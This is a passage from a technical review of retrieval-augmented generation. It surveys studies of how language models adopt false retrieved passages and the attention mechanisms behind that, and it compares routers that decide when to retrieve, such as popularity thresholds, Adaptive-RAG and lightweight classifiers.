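| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Adding the second and third columns of figures gives the share of right answers that each model dropped, from 41.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 79.2% for Llama 3. Averaged over the two situations, Llama 3 was right half the time, which is also what a program that always copied the document would score. (Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o. That is half the 60.8% in the table, apparently because they divided by the cases from both situations.)

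Models were less likely to switch to the document's answer when they were more confident in their own. For the three models whose token probabilities are available, Wu and colleagues compared the probability a model had assigned to its direct answer with how often it switched. Each additional 10 percentage points of probability went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 percentage points in switching, depending on the domain. Even at the steepest rate, a model with complete confidence would be only 45 percentage points less likely to switch than a model with none.

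The model also adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the model's own answer. On this trend, a model is more likely to reject a tenfold overdose than a dose that is 20% too high. The errors a model is most likely to adopt are therefore also the ones a reader would find hardest to spot.

Adding four more retrieved documents made GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus follow the false document less often, but also lowered their overall accuracy. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the test with errors.

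### What newer models do

Newer models can do worse than those in ClashEval when the prompt gives no guidance. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions, such as a sentence that named the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the false sentences, GPT-5.5 had answered 279 of the questions correctly. With them, it avoided the false answer on only about 7 of the 450, so it gave up at least 97% of its correct answers.

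The models may have switched answers partly because a question that directly follows a sentence containing an answer looks like a reading exercise. GPT-5.5 switched less often when it had answered the question earlier in the conversation and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. It still switched for 94.6% of the least popular subjects and 71.0% of the most popular.

*IRB* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Frontier models that had the right answer mostly kept it when the search missed some of the documents needed, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made fewer errors than others. The two results may differ because a passage that lacks the answer gives a model less to copy than a sentence stating a false one, although neither experiment tested this directly.

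### From clean to misleading passages

Real searches often return true and false passages together. Yigit-Sert tested two models on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave each model three passages per question, of which zero, one, two or all three were false. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 wrote the false ones in the style of an encyclopaedia.

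The table shows accuracy on the questions that each model had answered correctly without documents, so the starting point is 100%.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| 1 | 58.1% | 52.1% |
| 2 | 54.1% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 43.2% | 43.7% |

Accuracy fell as the share of false passages rose, apart from a one-question difference in Llama's last row. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model answered 86 billion without passages, "more than 86 billion" with true passages, and 97 billion when two of the three passages were false.

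But most of the loss occurred even with true passages. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers with true passages and 42 with false ones. The true passages were probably better than an ordinary search would return, because Yigit-Sert included the right answer in the search query. But Wikipedia is a poor source for some of the questions, such as whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight. Chance also contributed to the loss, because a single run determined which questions counted as known. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the decline from row to row than for the size of the loss in the first row.

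The wrong answers also became more assertive, so their tone would give a user little warning. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and the average for both models was about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones.

### Telling the model which source to use

If a model follows documents because it treats doing so as its task, changing the instruction should change the result. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters. They first identified facts that each model stated consistently however they worded the question. For each fact, they prepared a passage that agreed with it, a plausible contradiction and an absurd one. For example, if a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars,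 the plausible alternative was the gravity of Mars and the absurd one was a dance party.

When told to answer only from the passage, the models scored best if it agreed with what they had learned and worst if it was absurd. When told to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge, they still scored lower if the passage contradicted that knowledge. Conflict had little effect when the models only had to copy out a sentence. The instructions changed how much each source influenced the answers, but neither source lost its influence entirely.

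Larger, newer models follow such instructions much better. *Three Regimes* gave five models 100 questions, each with a false sentence as the document. When told to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer every time. When told instead that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer less often. The rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-5.2 did much worse when the conflicting text was highly plausible, whereas the test in *Three Regimes* used one bare sentence with a warning.

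A prompt that sounds careful can make this problem worse. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote a true and a false news-style passage for each of 1,827 questions about events that happened before the models' training ended. In their baseline prompt, they told the model that the passage might be wrong and that it should give the answer it believed. In a second prompt, "Verify", they told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain.

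Switching from the baseline prompt to Verify raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer from 42.7% to 74.8%. For o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. Verify also made both models less accurate with true passages, mostly because they abstained. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. For example, o4-mini was asked which caucus two members of Congress, Greene and Gosar, tried to form in 2021. Under the baseline prompt, it correctly answered the America First Caucus with either passage. Under Verify, it accepted the false passage's "Freedom First Caucus" and abstained when the passage was true.

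The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority, not from checking it. Lai and Huang tested the two instructions separately on 902 questions about events after the models' training. Telling o4-mini only to prioritize the passage raised its rate of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. Adding a check for relevance and consistency lowered the rate only to 95.6%. The rate also rose and then fell for the other four models, although the prompts differed in wording too. The check does little against a fluent false passage because such a passage is both relevant and consistent.

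### Recalling and copying inside the model

Researchers only partly understand what happens inside a model when a document contradicts what it learned in training. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, components called attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. If the prompt contains a false answer, the model can copy that answer or recall the one it learned.

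*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) examined this competition with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Some attention heads, called "memory heads", pushed the output towards the remembered answer, Warsaw, while others pushed it towards the copied one, London. Turning down one memory head switched more than 80% of the model's answers to the city in the prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also found both kinds of head, and traced the conflict to the point where they feed information to the last token before the answer.

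If the answer depends on which signal is stronger, a well-learned fact should be harder to displace. This fits the effect of confidence in ClashEval and may help explain why Pandey's small models lost so many of their correct answers. *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the capitals experiment with 31 models and five more kinds of fact. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often on average. In every model family, the remembered and copied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network's layers.

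The idea of fixed memory heads is probably too simple, though. *Memory vs. Context?* cites later work in which heads swapped roles after a slight change in the conflict. Its results depended heavily on wording. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. The effect of unrelated text varied by model. When about 128 tokens on plant biology were placed between the false statement and the question, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model copied the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text reduced copying in some Qwen3 and Ministral models.

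Training models to follow instructions is another suspected cause, since it rewards them for using what the user provides. Averaged over six kinds of fact, this training made Qwen3 models give the remembered answer 12.7 percentage points less often than the untuned versions, but it made Ministral 3 Instruct models give it 20.9 points more often. So the training does not simply teach models to defer to the prompt. It may teach the strongest commercial models to use whichever source the prompt favours, which would explain why GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence every time under one instruction but 6% of the time under another.

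Attention can also cause failures when the retrieved text is good. *When RAG Hurts*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studied models that answer questions about images. Retrieved text drew attention away from the image as a whole, and the remaining attention on the image shifted from relevant to irrelevant parts. As a result, the models failed on questions they had answered correctly without the text, even when the text was highly relevant or contained the answer. The paper's fix, which needs no retraining, presents the question twice, to separate looking at the image from reading the text, and mixes the resulting attention patterns. This repaired up to 74.68% of the failures, which is good evidence that misplaced attention caused many of them. The finding may not apply to text-only systems, because they have no image to draw attention away from.

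### Resisting bad documents without rejecting good ones

A model that never changed its answer would not be misled by bad documents, but it also could not use good ones to correct what it had learned wrong or what had gone out of date. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes this opposite failure, in which models ignore a document because it conflicts with what they learned. *Three Regimes* attributes much of the disagreement between older studies to how the researchers made their documents. Models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time when given Longpre and colleagues' edited passages, in which the new name did not fit the rest of the text. When given fluent passages written to support the false answer, they followed them about 96% of the time.

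Some models are better at resisting false documents without being worse at accepting true ones. In ClashEval, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both accepted about 90% of the documents that corrected their mistakes, but Opus adopted a false answer half as often as GPT-4o. But making a given model more resistant to false documents usually makes it accept fewer true ones.

Chen and colleagues measured that drawback for a five-step prompt. The model states the answer the document implies, states its own answer, compares the two, isolates the claim behind any conflict, and then decides. They tested the prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2,250 questions, each paired with an original and a falsified document.

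| Prompt | Original documents | Falsified documents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five steps | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The five steps gained 15.1 points on falsified documents and lost 17.7 on the originals. If a share m of the documents is false, the two prompts do equally well when

17.7 × (1 − m) = 15.1 × m

This gives m = 0.54, so the five-step prompt improves accuracy only if more than half of the documents are false. Oddly, accuracy with this prompt was higher on falsified documents than on originals. Chen and colleagues suggest that many falsified documents still contained other evidence for the right answer, and that the scoring may have credited hedged replies. Three Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations already scored 76% to 79% on the falsified documents with the standard prompt, and the five-step prompt added only 2 to 5 points.

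Training can involve a similar but smaller trade-off. Amiraz and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, one with ordinary search results and one with strongly distracting passages. When the prompt lacked a relevant passage, the second copy answered 32.0% of questions correctly, compared with 21.0% for the first. When the prompt contained one, the second copy did slightly worse, with 59.8% correct compared with 62.4%. Overall accuracy was 49.4% for the second copy and 46.9% for the first, so the gain outweighed the loss on that mix of prompts.

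Lai and Huang found one case in which models could resist false passages with almost no loss of accuracy on true ones. They warned the models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told them to put their own knowledge first. On questions about events from before the end of training, this lowered false answers in all five models compared with the baseline prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. It also restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to false passages under Verify. But GPT-5.1 could already answer 78% of these questions without a passage, so it had little need for the true passages.

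Documents matter more for events after training ended, because the models could answer at most 10% of those questions by themselves. On these questions, the same warning reduced o4-mini's false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and it lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. A model that knows so little about an event has few grounds for telling a false report from a true one. With the Verify prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted fewer false answers (60.9% instead of 71.6%), but its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. Both drops occurred mostly because it abstained more often.

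*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that existing methods run into this trade-off because they decide in advance whether to favour the model's own answer or the document. On its benchmark, which changes only the document for each question, each method did well with either correct documents or incorrect ones, but not both. Because a conflict between the model and a document does not by itself show which is wrong, the paper proposes also estimating how reliable the documents are in general. A system that searches a curated medical reference would then need stronger grounds for overruling a document than one that searches internet forums.

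## Deciding from the question alone: popularity rules and Adaptive-RAG

A system can avoid some misleading documents by not searching when the model already knows the answer. The routers that require the least computation use only the question to decide whether to search. They rely on a property of the question that predicts what the model knows, and the simplest is how well known the question's subject is.

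### A popularity threshold

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues retrieve documents only when the question's subject has fewer monthly Wikipedia page views than a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each of the 16 relation types in PopQA, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth. To choose each threshold, they try many values and count how many questions the system gets right when it answers with documents below the threshold and without them above it. Five invented questions about film directors show how this works.

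| Monthly page views of the film | Direct answer | Answer with documents |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | wrong | right |
| 900 | wrong | right |
| 4,000 | right | right |
| 20,000 | right | wrong |
| 90,000 | right | right |

Always retrieving gets four of the five questions right, and never retrieving gets three. A threshold of 1,000 views gets all five right with only two searches.

The relation type matters because models can guess some answers without knowing the subject. For example, a person's name often hints at their nationality. In PopQA, accuracy on questions about directors rose clearly with popularity, but accuracy on questions about countries was high regardless of popularity.

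Mallen and colleagues set the thresholds on 75% of PopQA, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Their best combination with GPT-3 scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. It used the paragraph from a dense retriever for obscure subjects and GenRead for popular ones. In GenRead, the model writes its own background passage before answering, so the 46.5% does not isolate the effect of choosing between retrieval and a direct answer.

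The rule also cut GPT-3's API bill by about half, but apparently not in that combination. A thousand questions cost $0.46 with direct answers, $2.80 with BM25 passages, $3.08 with dense retrieval and $3.25 with GenRead. When paired with BM25, GPT-3 retrieved for 40% of questions, which gives

0.4 × $2.80 + 0.6 × $0.46 = $1.40

This is half the cost of always using BM25. The 46.5% combination would save nothing at these prices, because having GPT-3 write a passage costs more than fetching one.

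Savings were smaller in other settings. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters stored so few facts that the rule almost always chose retrieval, and it barely improved their accuracy. On models that Mallen and colleagues ran on their own machines, the rule reduced running time by at most 9%. On EntityQuestions, a question set mostly about obscure subjects, it lowered API costs by 15% without losing accuracy.

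Popularity provided little benefit in a later test. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained a router on the page views of the entities in each question and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, the router retrieved for 15% of questions and scored 63.2%, compared with 63.6% for never retrieving and 61.0% for always retrieving. On Natural Questions, it retrieved for 92% and scored 49.8%, compared with 49.6% for always retrieving. In both cases, the router did little more than choose the better fixed policy for that question set. An oracle router would have scored 73.6% on TriviaQA and 60.8% on Natural Questions.

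PopQA suits the popularity rule unusually well. Its questions come from templates, so the system is given the subject and relation type, whereas it must first identify them in an ordinary question. Page views also change over time. In a multi-hop question, the named entity may not be the one whose facts the model lacks. For example, Radiohead's fame does not show whether a model can correctly answer when the band's singer was born.

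### Counting the fact as well as the entity

Even a famous person has little-known facts, so Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, built a question set called WiTQA to separate the popularity of an entity from that of a fact about it. They extracted facts from Wikipedia article summaries. For each of 14,837 questions, they then counted how often the entity appears as the subject of a fact and how often it appears with the relation in the question, such as "educated at".

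One WiTQA question is where George H. W. Bush was educated. Bush is in the top 11% of the dataset's entities by popularity, but the combination of Bush and "educated at" is below the median. GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale without documents. Given a passage that BM25 retrieved about Bush's presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, the model answered Texas A&M.

Maekawa and colleagues split the questions at the median of each count and compared the models' accuracy without retrieval to how often BM25 found a passage containing the answer.

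| | Well-known entity | Obscure entity |
|---|---|---|
| **Common fact** | GPT models exceed 80% without documents | Large models do at least as well as the search |
| **Rare fact** | Search finds the answer less than 60% of the time, and large models do at least as well | Even GPT-4 struggles, and retrieval helps |

The search does poorly on rare facts about famous entities because many passages mention the entity but few state the fact. A rule based only on the entity's popularity would skip retrieval for these questions, which happens to be right for large models with BM25. But it would retrieve for common facts about obscure entities, even though large models often already know those facts.

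The resulting rule retrieves only when both counts fall below their thresholds. (One sentence in the paper's appendix has the rule backwards.) Maekawa and colleagues set the thresholds for each relation using half the questions and tested the rule on the other half. The rule improved accuracy by 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4 over never retrieving and always retrieving, and with GPT-4 it retrieved for only 27.7% of questions.

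These gains depend on a fairly weak search. In all four groups, two retrievers trained on question-answering data found passages containing the answer more often than the models answered correctly without retrieval. Skipping the search helps less with such a retriever. The GPT models also often replied that the passage lacked the necessary information, so part of the benefit of skipping the search came from avoiding refusals that a different prompt might have prevented.

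Page views and Wikipedia counts are both proxies for how often an entity appeared in the model's training text. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted this directly for OLMo-2, a model family whose training text is public. Its system searches before answering if the entities in the question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in about 4 trillion tokens of that text. On 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, this check alone gave the 7-billion-parameter model an exact match score of 27.6%, compared with 23.7% for always retrieving once and 20.1% for never retrieving. It triggered a search on about three-quarters of the questions. The full system, which also checks the sentences the model writes, scored 32.7%.

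### Adaptive-RAG's three routes

A popularity rule decides only whether to search. Adaptive-RAG, from Jeong and colleagues, also decides how much to search. A classifier reads the question and chooses one of three routes:

- **A, no retrieval:** the model answers directly.
- **B, one step:** the system searches once and the model answers from the results.
- **C, several steps:** the model reasons towards an answer one sentence at a time, and the system searches again after each sentence, until the model reaches an answer or a step limit.

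The classifier is T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which is small compared with the models that write the answers. The answering model needs no retraining. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey from November 2026, still lists Adaptive-RAG among the methods for deciding how much to retrieve, alongside one that lets the user choose the balance between accuracy and cost.

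No existing question set had labels for the route each question needs, so Jeong and colleagues created them automatically. They ran all three strategies on 400 questions from each of six sets: SQuAD, Natural Questions, TriviaQA, MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question gets the label of the simplest strategy that answers it correctly. If all three fail, the question gets label B if it comes from a single-hop set and C if it comes from a multi-hop set. They then added questions labelled only by the type of set they came from.

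Three questions show how the rule works. The logo and Cabot questions come from Jeong and colleagues, and the Litman question comes from WiTQA. GPT-3.5 gave all the answers except the one-step answer to the Cabot question, which is an assumption.

| Question | No retrieval | One step | Several steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which famous logo changed to a flat sans-serif font in its first major change since 1999? | Google (right) | Microsoft (wrong) | Makes no difference | A |
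| Where was Ellen Litman educated? | Stanford (wrong) | University of Pittsburgh (right) | Makes no difference | B |
| Who is the child of the Italian navigator who explored, for the English, the eastern coast of the continent where César Gaytan was born? | John Cabot (wrong) | John Cabot (wrong) | Sebastian Cabot (right) | C |

If every strategy had failed, the fallback would still have labeled the Litman question B and the Cabot question C. Those labels would be guesses based on how someone built the question set, not on what helped the model.

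### Label A does not mean that documents do harm

The logo question gets label A because GPT-3.5 can answer it without documents, and the label doesn't record that the documents mislead the model. Another WiTQA question is what country Chicago is in. GPT-3.5 answered it correctly with and without a passage, so it would get label A too. An unnecessary search wastes a little time on the Chicago question but produces a wrong answer on the logo question.

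Label A therefore combines the "both right" and "hurt" cells. On PopQA, about three in ten of the questions labelled A for GPT-3 would be "hurt" questions. Training penalises the classifier equally for sending either kind to retrieval, so it learns which questions the model can answer by itself. This may prevent some harm as a side effect, but the labels don't identify which of those questions the model would get wrong after retrieval.

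*Zero-RAG* (2025) trains its router on a similar label, namely whether the model already knows the answer. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) instead compares the model with and without documents. It labels a question "need RAG" only if the documents make the correct answer a more probable than before:

log p(a | q, d) > log p(a | q)

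Under this rule, every question on which documents lower the probability of the right answer is labeled "not need RAG", whether or not the model could answer it directly. But the label does not distinguish harmful documents from useless ones. The rule also assigns retrieval when the probability rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, which may not change the answer. A router meant to avoid harm could use the size and direction of the change instead of a two-way label, so that retrieving harmful documents counts as a worse mistake than retrieving useless ones.

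Adaptive-RAG's labels also depend on the answering model. In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of the TriviaQA questions directly, while FLAN-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered 27.0%. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the smaller model would therefore change about half of the set from label A to another label. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) warns more generally that trained classifiers may not carry over when the classifier or the answering model changes. Changing the retriever can also change the labels, since a better search turns some C questions into B questions. A developer who replaces the answering model or the retriever should run the three strategies again and retrain the classifier.

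### Results with GPT-3.5

Jeong and colleagues tested 3,000 questions, 500 from each set. Time in the table is relative to one retrieval step.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Retrieval steps per question | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 44.27% | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Always one step | 45.27% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Popularity threshold | 45.30% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 48.97% | 1.03 | 1.46 |
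| Always several steps | 49.70% | 2.81 | 3.33 |
| Oracle router | 58.57% | 0.50 | 1.03 |

Adaptive-RAG answered 111 more questions correctly than always retrieving once, but took 46% longer. It answered 22 fewer correctly than always using several steps, in less than half the time. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of 22 questions in 3,000 could easily be chance. Adaptive-RAG's clearest benefit is therefore the time it saves over the multi-step strategy while nearly matching its accuracy.

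The popularity threshold might have done better here if it had been tuned for accuracy, as Mallen and colleagues did. Jeong and colleagues seem to have split each question set in half by popularity instead, because the threshold retrieved for half the questions in every set, even TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5 did best without any documents.

The oracle router scored 9.6 points above Adaptive-RAG with half as many retrieval steps. Luck inflates the oracle's score somewhat, but the size of the gap suggests that the classifier often chose the wrong route.

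### Where the classifier goes wrong

The detailed error figures for the classifier appear to come from the test with FLAN-T5-XL, not GPT-3.5, because the answer scores and running times reported with them match that model's. The classifier chose the labelled route for 54.5% of questions. Each row below shows where it sent questions with a given label. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

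| Correct label | Sent to no retrieval | Sent to one step | Sent to several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no retrieval) | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| B (one step) | 10% | 66% | 23% |
| C (several steps) | 3% | 31% | 65% |

The classifier was worst at recognising questions that needed no documents. It identified only 31% of them, and sent 47% to one retrieval step and 22% to several. Across all questions, it sent 8.6% to no retrieval, 53.3% to one step and 38.1% to several. The unnecessary searches added a lot of time, because the average question took 0.35 seconds without retrieval, 3.08 seconds with one step and 27.18 seconds with several.

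The 54.5% seems to leave out questions that every strategy failed. FLAN-T5-XL answered 16.0% of all questions correctly without retrieval, and the oracle router answered 49.9% correctly. Label A would then make up about 32% of the questions that at least one strategy answered correctly, which matches the share implied by the classifier's accuracy on each label. By this estimate, the classifier correctly sent about 4.9% of all questions to no retrieval (31% of 16.0%). It sent 8.6% there in total, so more than two in five of the questions it sent there got a wrong answer.

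In this comparison, too little retrieval always leads to a wrong answer, because label B means that the direct answer was wrong and label C means that one step of retrieval failed as well. Too much retrieval does so only if the extra documents mislead the model. This difference makes it possible to estimate how much each kind of error contributed to the 7.8-point gap between Adaptive-RAG and the oracle router with FLAN-T5-XL.

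One step alone answered 38.9% of questions, so at most 11.0% can have needed several steps (49.9 − 38.9). At least 22.9% then needed exactly one. The classifier gave too little retrieval to about 34% of the C questions and 10% of the B questions, which cost at most

0.34 × 11.0 + 0.10 × 22.9 = 6.0 points

At least 1.8 points of the gap therefore come from questions that a simpler route would have answered correctly and a longer route got wrong. Harm from retrieval probably accounted for less of the gap than missing documents did, but it was not negligible.

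A classifier with 60 million parameters chose the labelled route for 53.5% of questions, only a point less than one with 770 million. When Jeong and colleagues trained the classifier only on the labels from actual outcomes, its accuracy rose to 60.3%, but the system's answers got worse. They suggest that, without the fallback labels, the classifier learned nothing about questions that all three strategies got wrong.

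### Skipping retrieval or adding steps?

Adaptive-RAG can beat retrieving once for every question either by skipping harmful searches or by adding useful ones. The GPT-3.5 accuracies below, given for each question set, help separate these two effects.

| Question set | No retrieval | One step | Adaptive-RAG | Several steps | Steps used by Adaptive-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 23.8% | 29.2% | 30.0% | 26.2% | 0.87 |
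| Natural Questions | 55.0% | 54.8% | 56.6% | 57.8% | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 65.8% | 73.8% | 68.0% | 0.22 |
| MuSiQue | 24.4% | 23.6% | 29.6% | 31.6% | 1.90 |
| HotpotQA | 43.2% | 45.6% | 47.0% | 52.2% | 0.93 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 62.4% | 1.59 |

On TriviaQA, retrieving once per question lowered accuracy by 10 points, and Adaptive-RAG recovered 8 of them. It averaged 0.22 retrieval steps per question, so it must have skipped retrieval for at least 78% of questions. Never retrieving would have been 2 points better, so the searches it did run lost more correct answers than they gained. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, Adaptive-RAG averaged more than one step per question, and most of its gains there probably came from the extra searches.

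Adaptive-RAG scored an average of 3.7 points higher than always retrieving once across all six sets. The next table splits this gain between the three single-hop sets and the three multi-hop sets, and gives the same split for the two FLAN-T5 models that Jeong and colleagues tested.

| Answering model | From single-hop sets | From multi-hop sets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +3.7 |
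| FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | −0.5 | +3.7 | +3.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | −1.0 | +2.8 | +1.9 |

For GPT-3.5, roughly half of the gain came from skipping retrieval, mostly on TriviaQA, and half from adding retrieval steps. The split is approximate because the classifier also skipped some searches on multi-hop sets and added some on single-hop ones. For the FLAN-T5 models, the whole gain came from adding steps, and the classifier slightly worsened results on single-hop questions. These models answered too few questions correctly without retrieval for skipping to help. When Marina and colleagues retested the method with Llama 3.1 8B, it clearly beat the best fixed choice on only two sets, both multi-hop.

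Much of Adaptive-RAG's success may come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to. With GPT-3.5, a router that used only this information, choosing multi-step retrieval for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and no retrieval for the other four datasets, would have scored 48.9%. That is within a tenth of a point of Adaptive-RAG, with about the same number of retrieval steps. Choosing this rule requires the test results, but it shows that a router can reach Adaptive-RAG's score without telling apart the questions within a dataset. Questions put to a deployed system do not come from six datasets with recognisable styles, so the classifier might do worse there.

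### Lightweight routers in 2026

A router can be much simpler than T5-Large if it only has to recognise the type of question. In *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG* (April 2026), Bansal and Agarwal trained such routers on the 7,727 questions of *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026). This benchmark treats the best strategy as depending on the question and the document collection together. Each question is labelled as factual (52.9%), reasoning across documents (17.1%) or summarisation (30.0%).

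Bansal and Agarwal compared three ways of describing a question to the router:

- TF-IDF weights each word and pair of words, with more weight for terms that are rare in other questions.
- MiniLM, a small neural network, turns the whole question into a vector of 384 numbers.
- A set of 23 hand-written features records properties such as length, the question word, negation and signs of a comparison.

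They trained five standard classifiers on each: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. None of these needs a search or a large language model to make its decision.

| Description of the question | Best classifier | Accuracy on question type | Simulated token savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | SVM | 93.2% | 28.1% |
| MiniLM | SVM | 90.3% | 27.4% |
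| Hand-written features | Neural network | 80.3% | 30.2% |
| None (always "factual") | None | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The router that used simple word weights (TF-IDF) did best, probably because words such as "summarize" and "compare" indicate the question type. Its F1 score, averaged over the three types, was 0.967 for legal questions but 0.803 for medical ones.

The 93.2% cannot be compared with the 54.5% for Adaptive-RAG's classifier, because the labels behind the 93.2% describe the kind of question, while most of Adaptive-RAG's labels depend on which strategy produced a right answer. A question's wording may show that it asks for a fact without showing whether a particular model can answer it correctly.

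The savings are also simulated. Bansal and Agarwal assigned each question type a retrieval method and added up token use from the benchmark, without generating any answers. Factual questions get one search (1.4 units of token use), reasoning questions a hybrid method (2.8) and summarisation questions repeated searches (3.5). The savings are relative to using repeated searches for every question, so calling every question factual saves the most, at 60.0%, but would presumably give many bad answers.

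Even as a simulated figure, the 28.1% saving is hard to reconcile with the router's accuracy. A perfect classifier would save 35.2%. The most wasteful mistake, sending a factual question to repeated searches, uses 2.1 extra units. Even if the TF-IDF router made this mistake on all 6.8% of the questions it misclassified, savings would fall by only 0.068 × 2.1 / 3.5, or 4.1 points, to 31.1%. One of the two published figures, or the description of how the units were assigned, must be wrong.

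The main limitation of these routers for the problem of harmful documents is that all three types lead to retrieval. The benchmark includes answering without retrieval, at a cost of 1.0, but the routers never choose it. They can reduce the use of long searches, but they cannot prevent a misleading document from changing an answer that would have been correct without retrieval.

### When the need depends on the collection

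The question alone does not show what the search will find. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied this problem at the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles, and compared five ways of searching it. The method that needed the least computation searched for the user's own words. The one that needed the most had a language model write a hypothetical answer, then searched for text similar to it. A second language model rated the results from 1 to 5.

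On a test set of 442 queries where the choice mattered, always using the most resource-intensive method scored 4.258 and an oracle router scored 4.733. The best classifier that saw only the query scored 4.269, closing 2.4% of the gap between them. More elaborate classifiers did worse. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that the missing information lies in the encyclopaedia's index, since the wording of a query does not show whether a matching article exists.

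The classifier also did badly on real traffic. Most of its training queries were synthetic, while actual users typed short phrases such as "human anatomy". It sent over 90% of 5,000 real queries to the most expensive method, although a search without a language model returned sources for 72.2% of a separate sample. A system that started with that simple search and tried another method only when it found nothing closed 30% of the gap on real queries. All five methods retrieve documents, so the study does not test whether to retrieve. Its scoring also favours methods that return results, because a query with no results automatically gets the lowest rating.

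Information from a first search does not always improve a router, however. Li, Zhang and Ming (2026), in *Beyond the Query*, trained pairs of routers to decide whether to run an extra retrieval step on documents, audio or video. Both routers in a pair received the query, but only one also received scores and statistics from the first search. The extra information improved the routing score by 0.016 on development data but by only 0.003 on 720 new queries, a gain that could be due to chance. An empty result list, the signal in the Danish system, is clear evidence that a search has failed, but a relevance score is weaker evidence, and the query may already reveal much of the same information.

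## Deciding from the model's uncertainty about its own answer

A router that sees only the question has to guess whether the model knows the answer. It has better evidence if the model answers first and the router measures how confident that answer was. The basic algorithm, in the version that She, Deng and colleagues (2026) use in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, has four steps:

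1. The model answers the question without documents.
2. The system computes a confidence score s for this direct answer.
3. If s is at least as high as a threshold τ, the system returns the direct answer.
4. Otherwise, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again with them in the prompt, and the system returns the second answer.

The algorithm prevents harm at step 3, because a misleading document cannot change a correct answer that has passed the threshold. Raising τ sends more questions to retrieval.

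### Signals of confidence

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let π₁ be the largest of these probabilities, π₂ the second largest, and so on. The first three signals below use the probabilities for a single token, and the fourth covers a whole answer of T tokens.

| Signal | Formula | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | π₁ | Token probabilities |
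| Margin | π₁ − π₂ | Token probabilities |
| Entropy | −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ | Token probabilities |
| Whole-answer uncertainty | −(1/T) × log P(answer) | Token probabilities |
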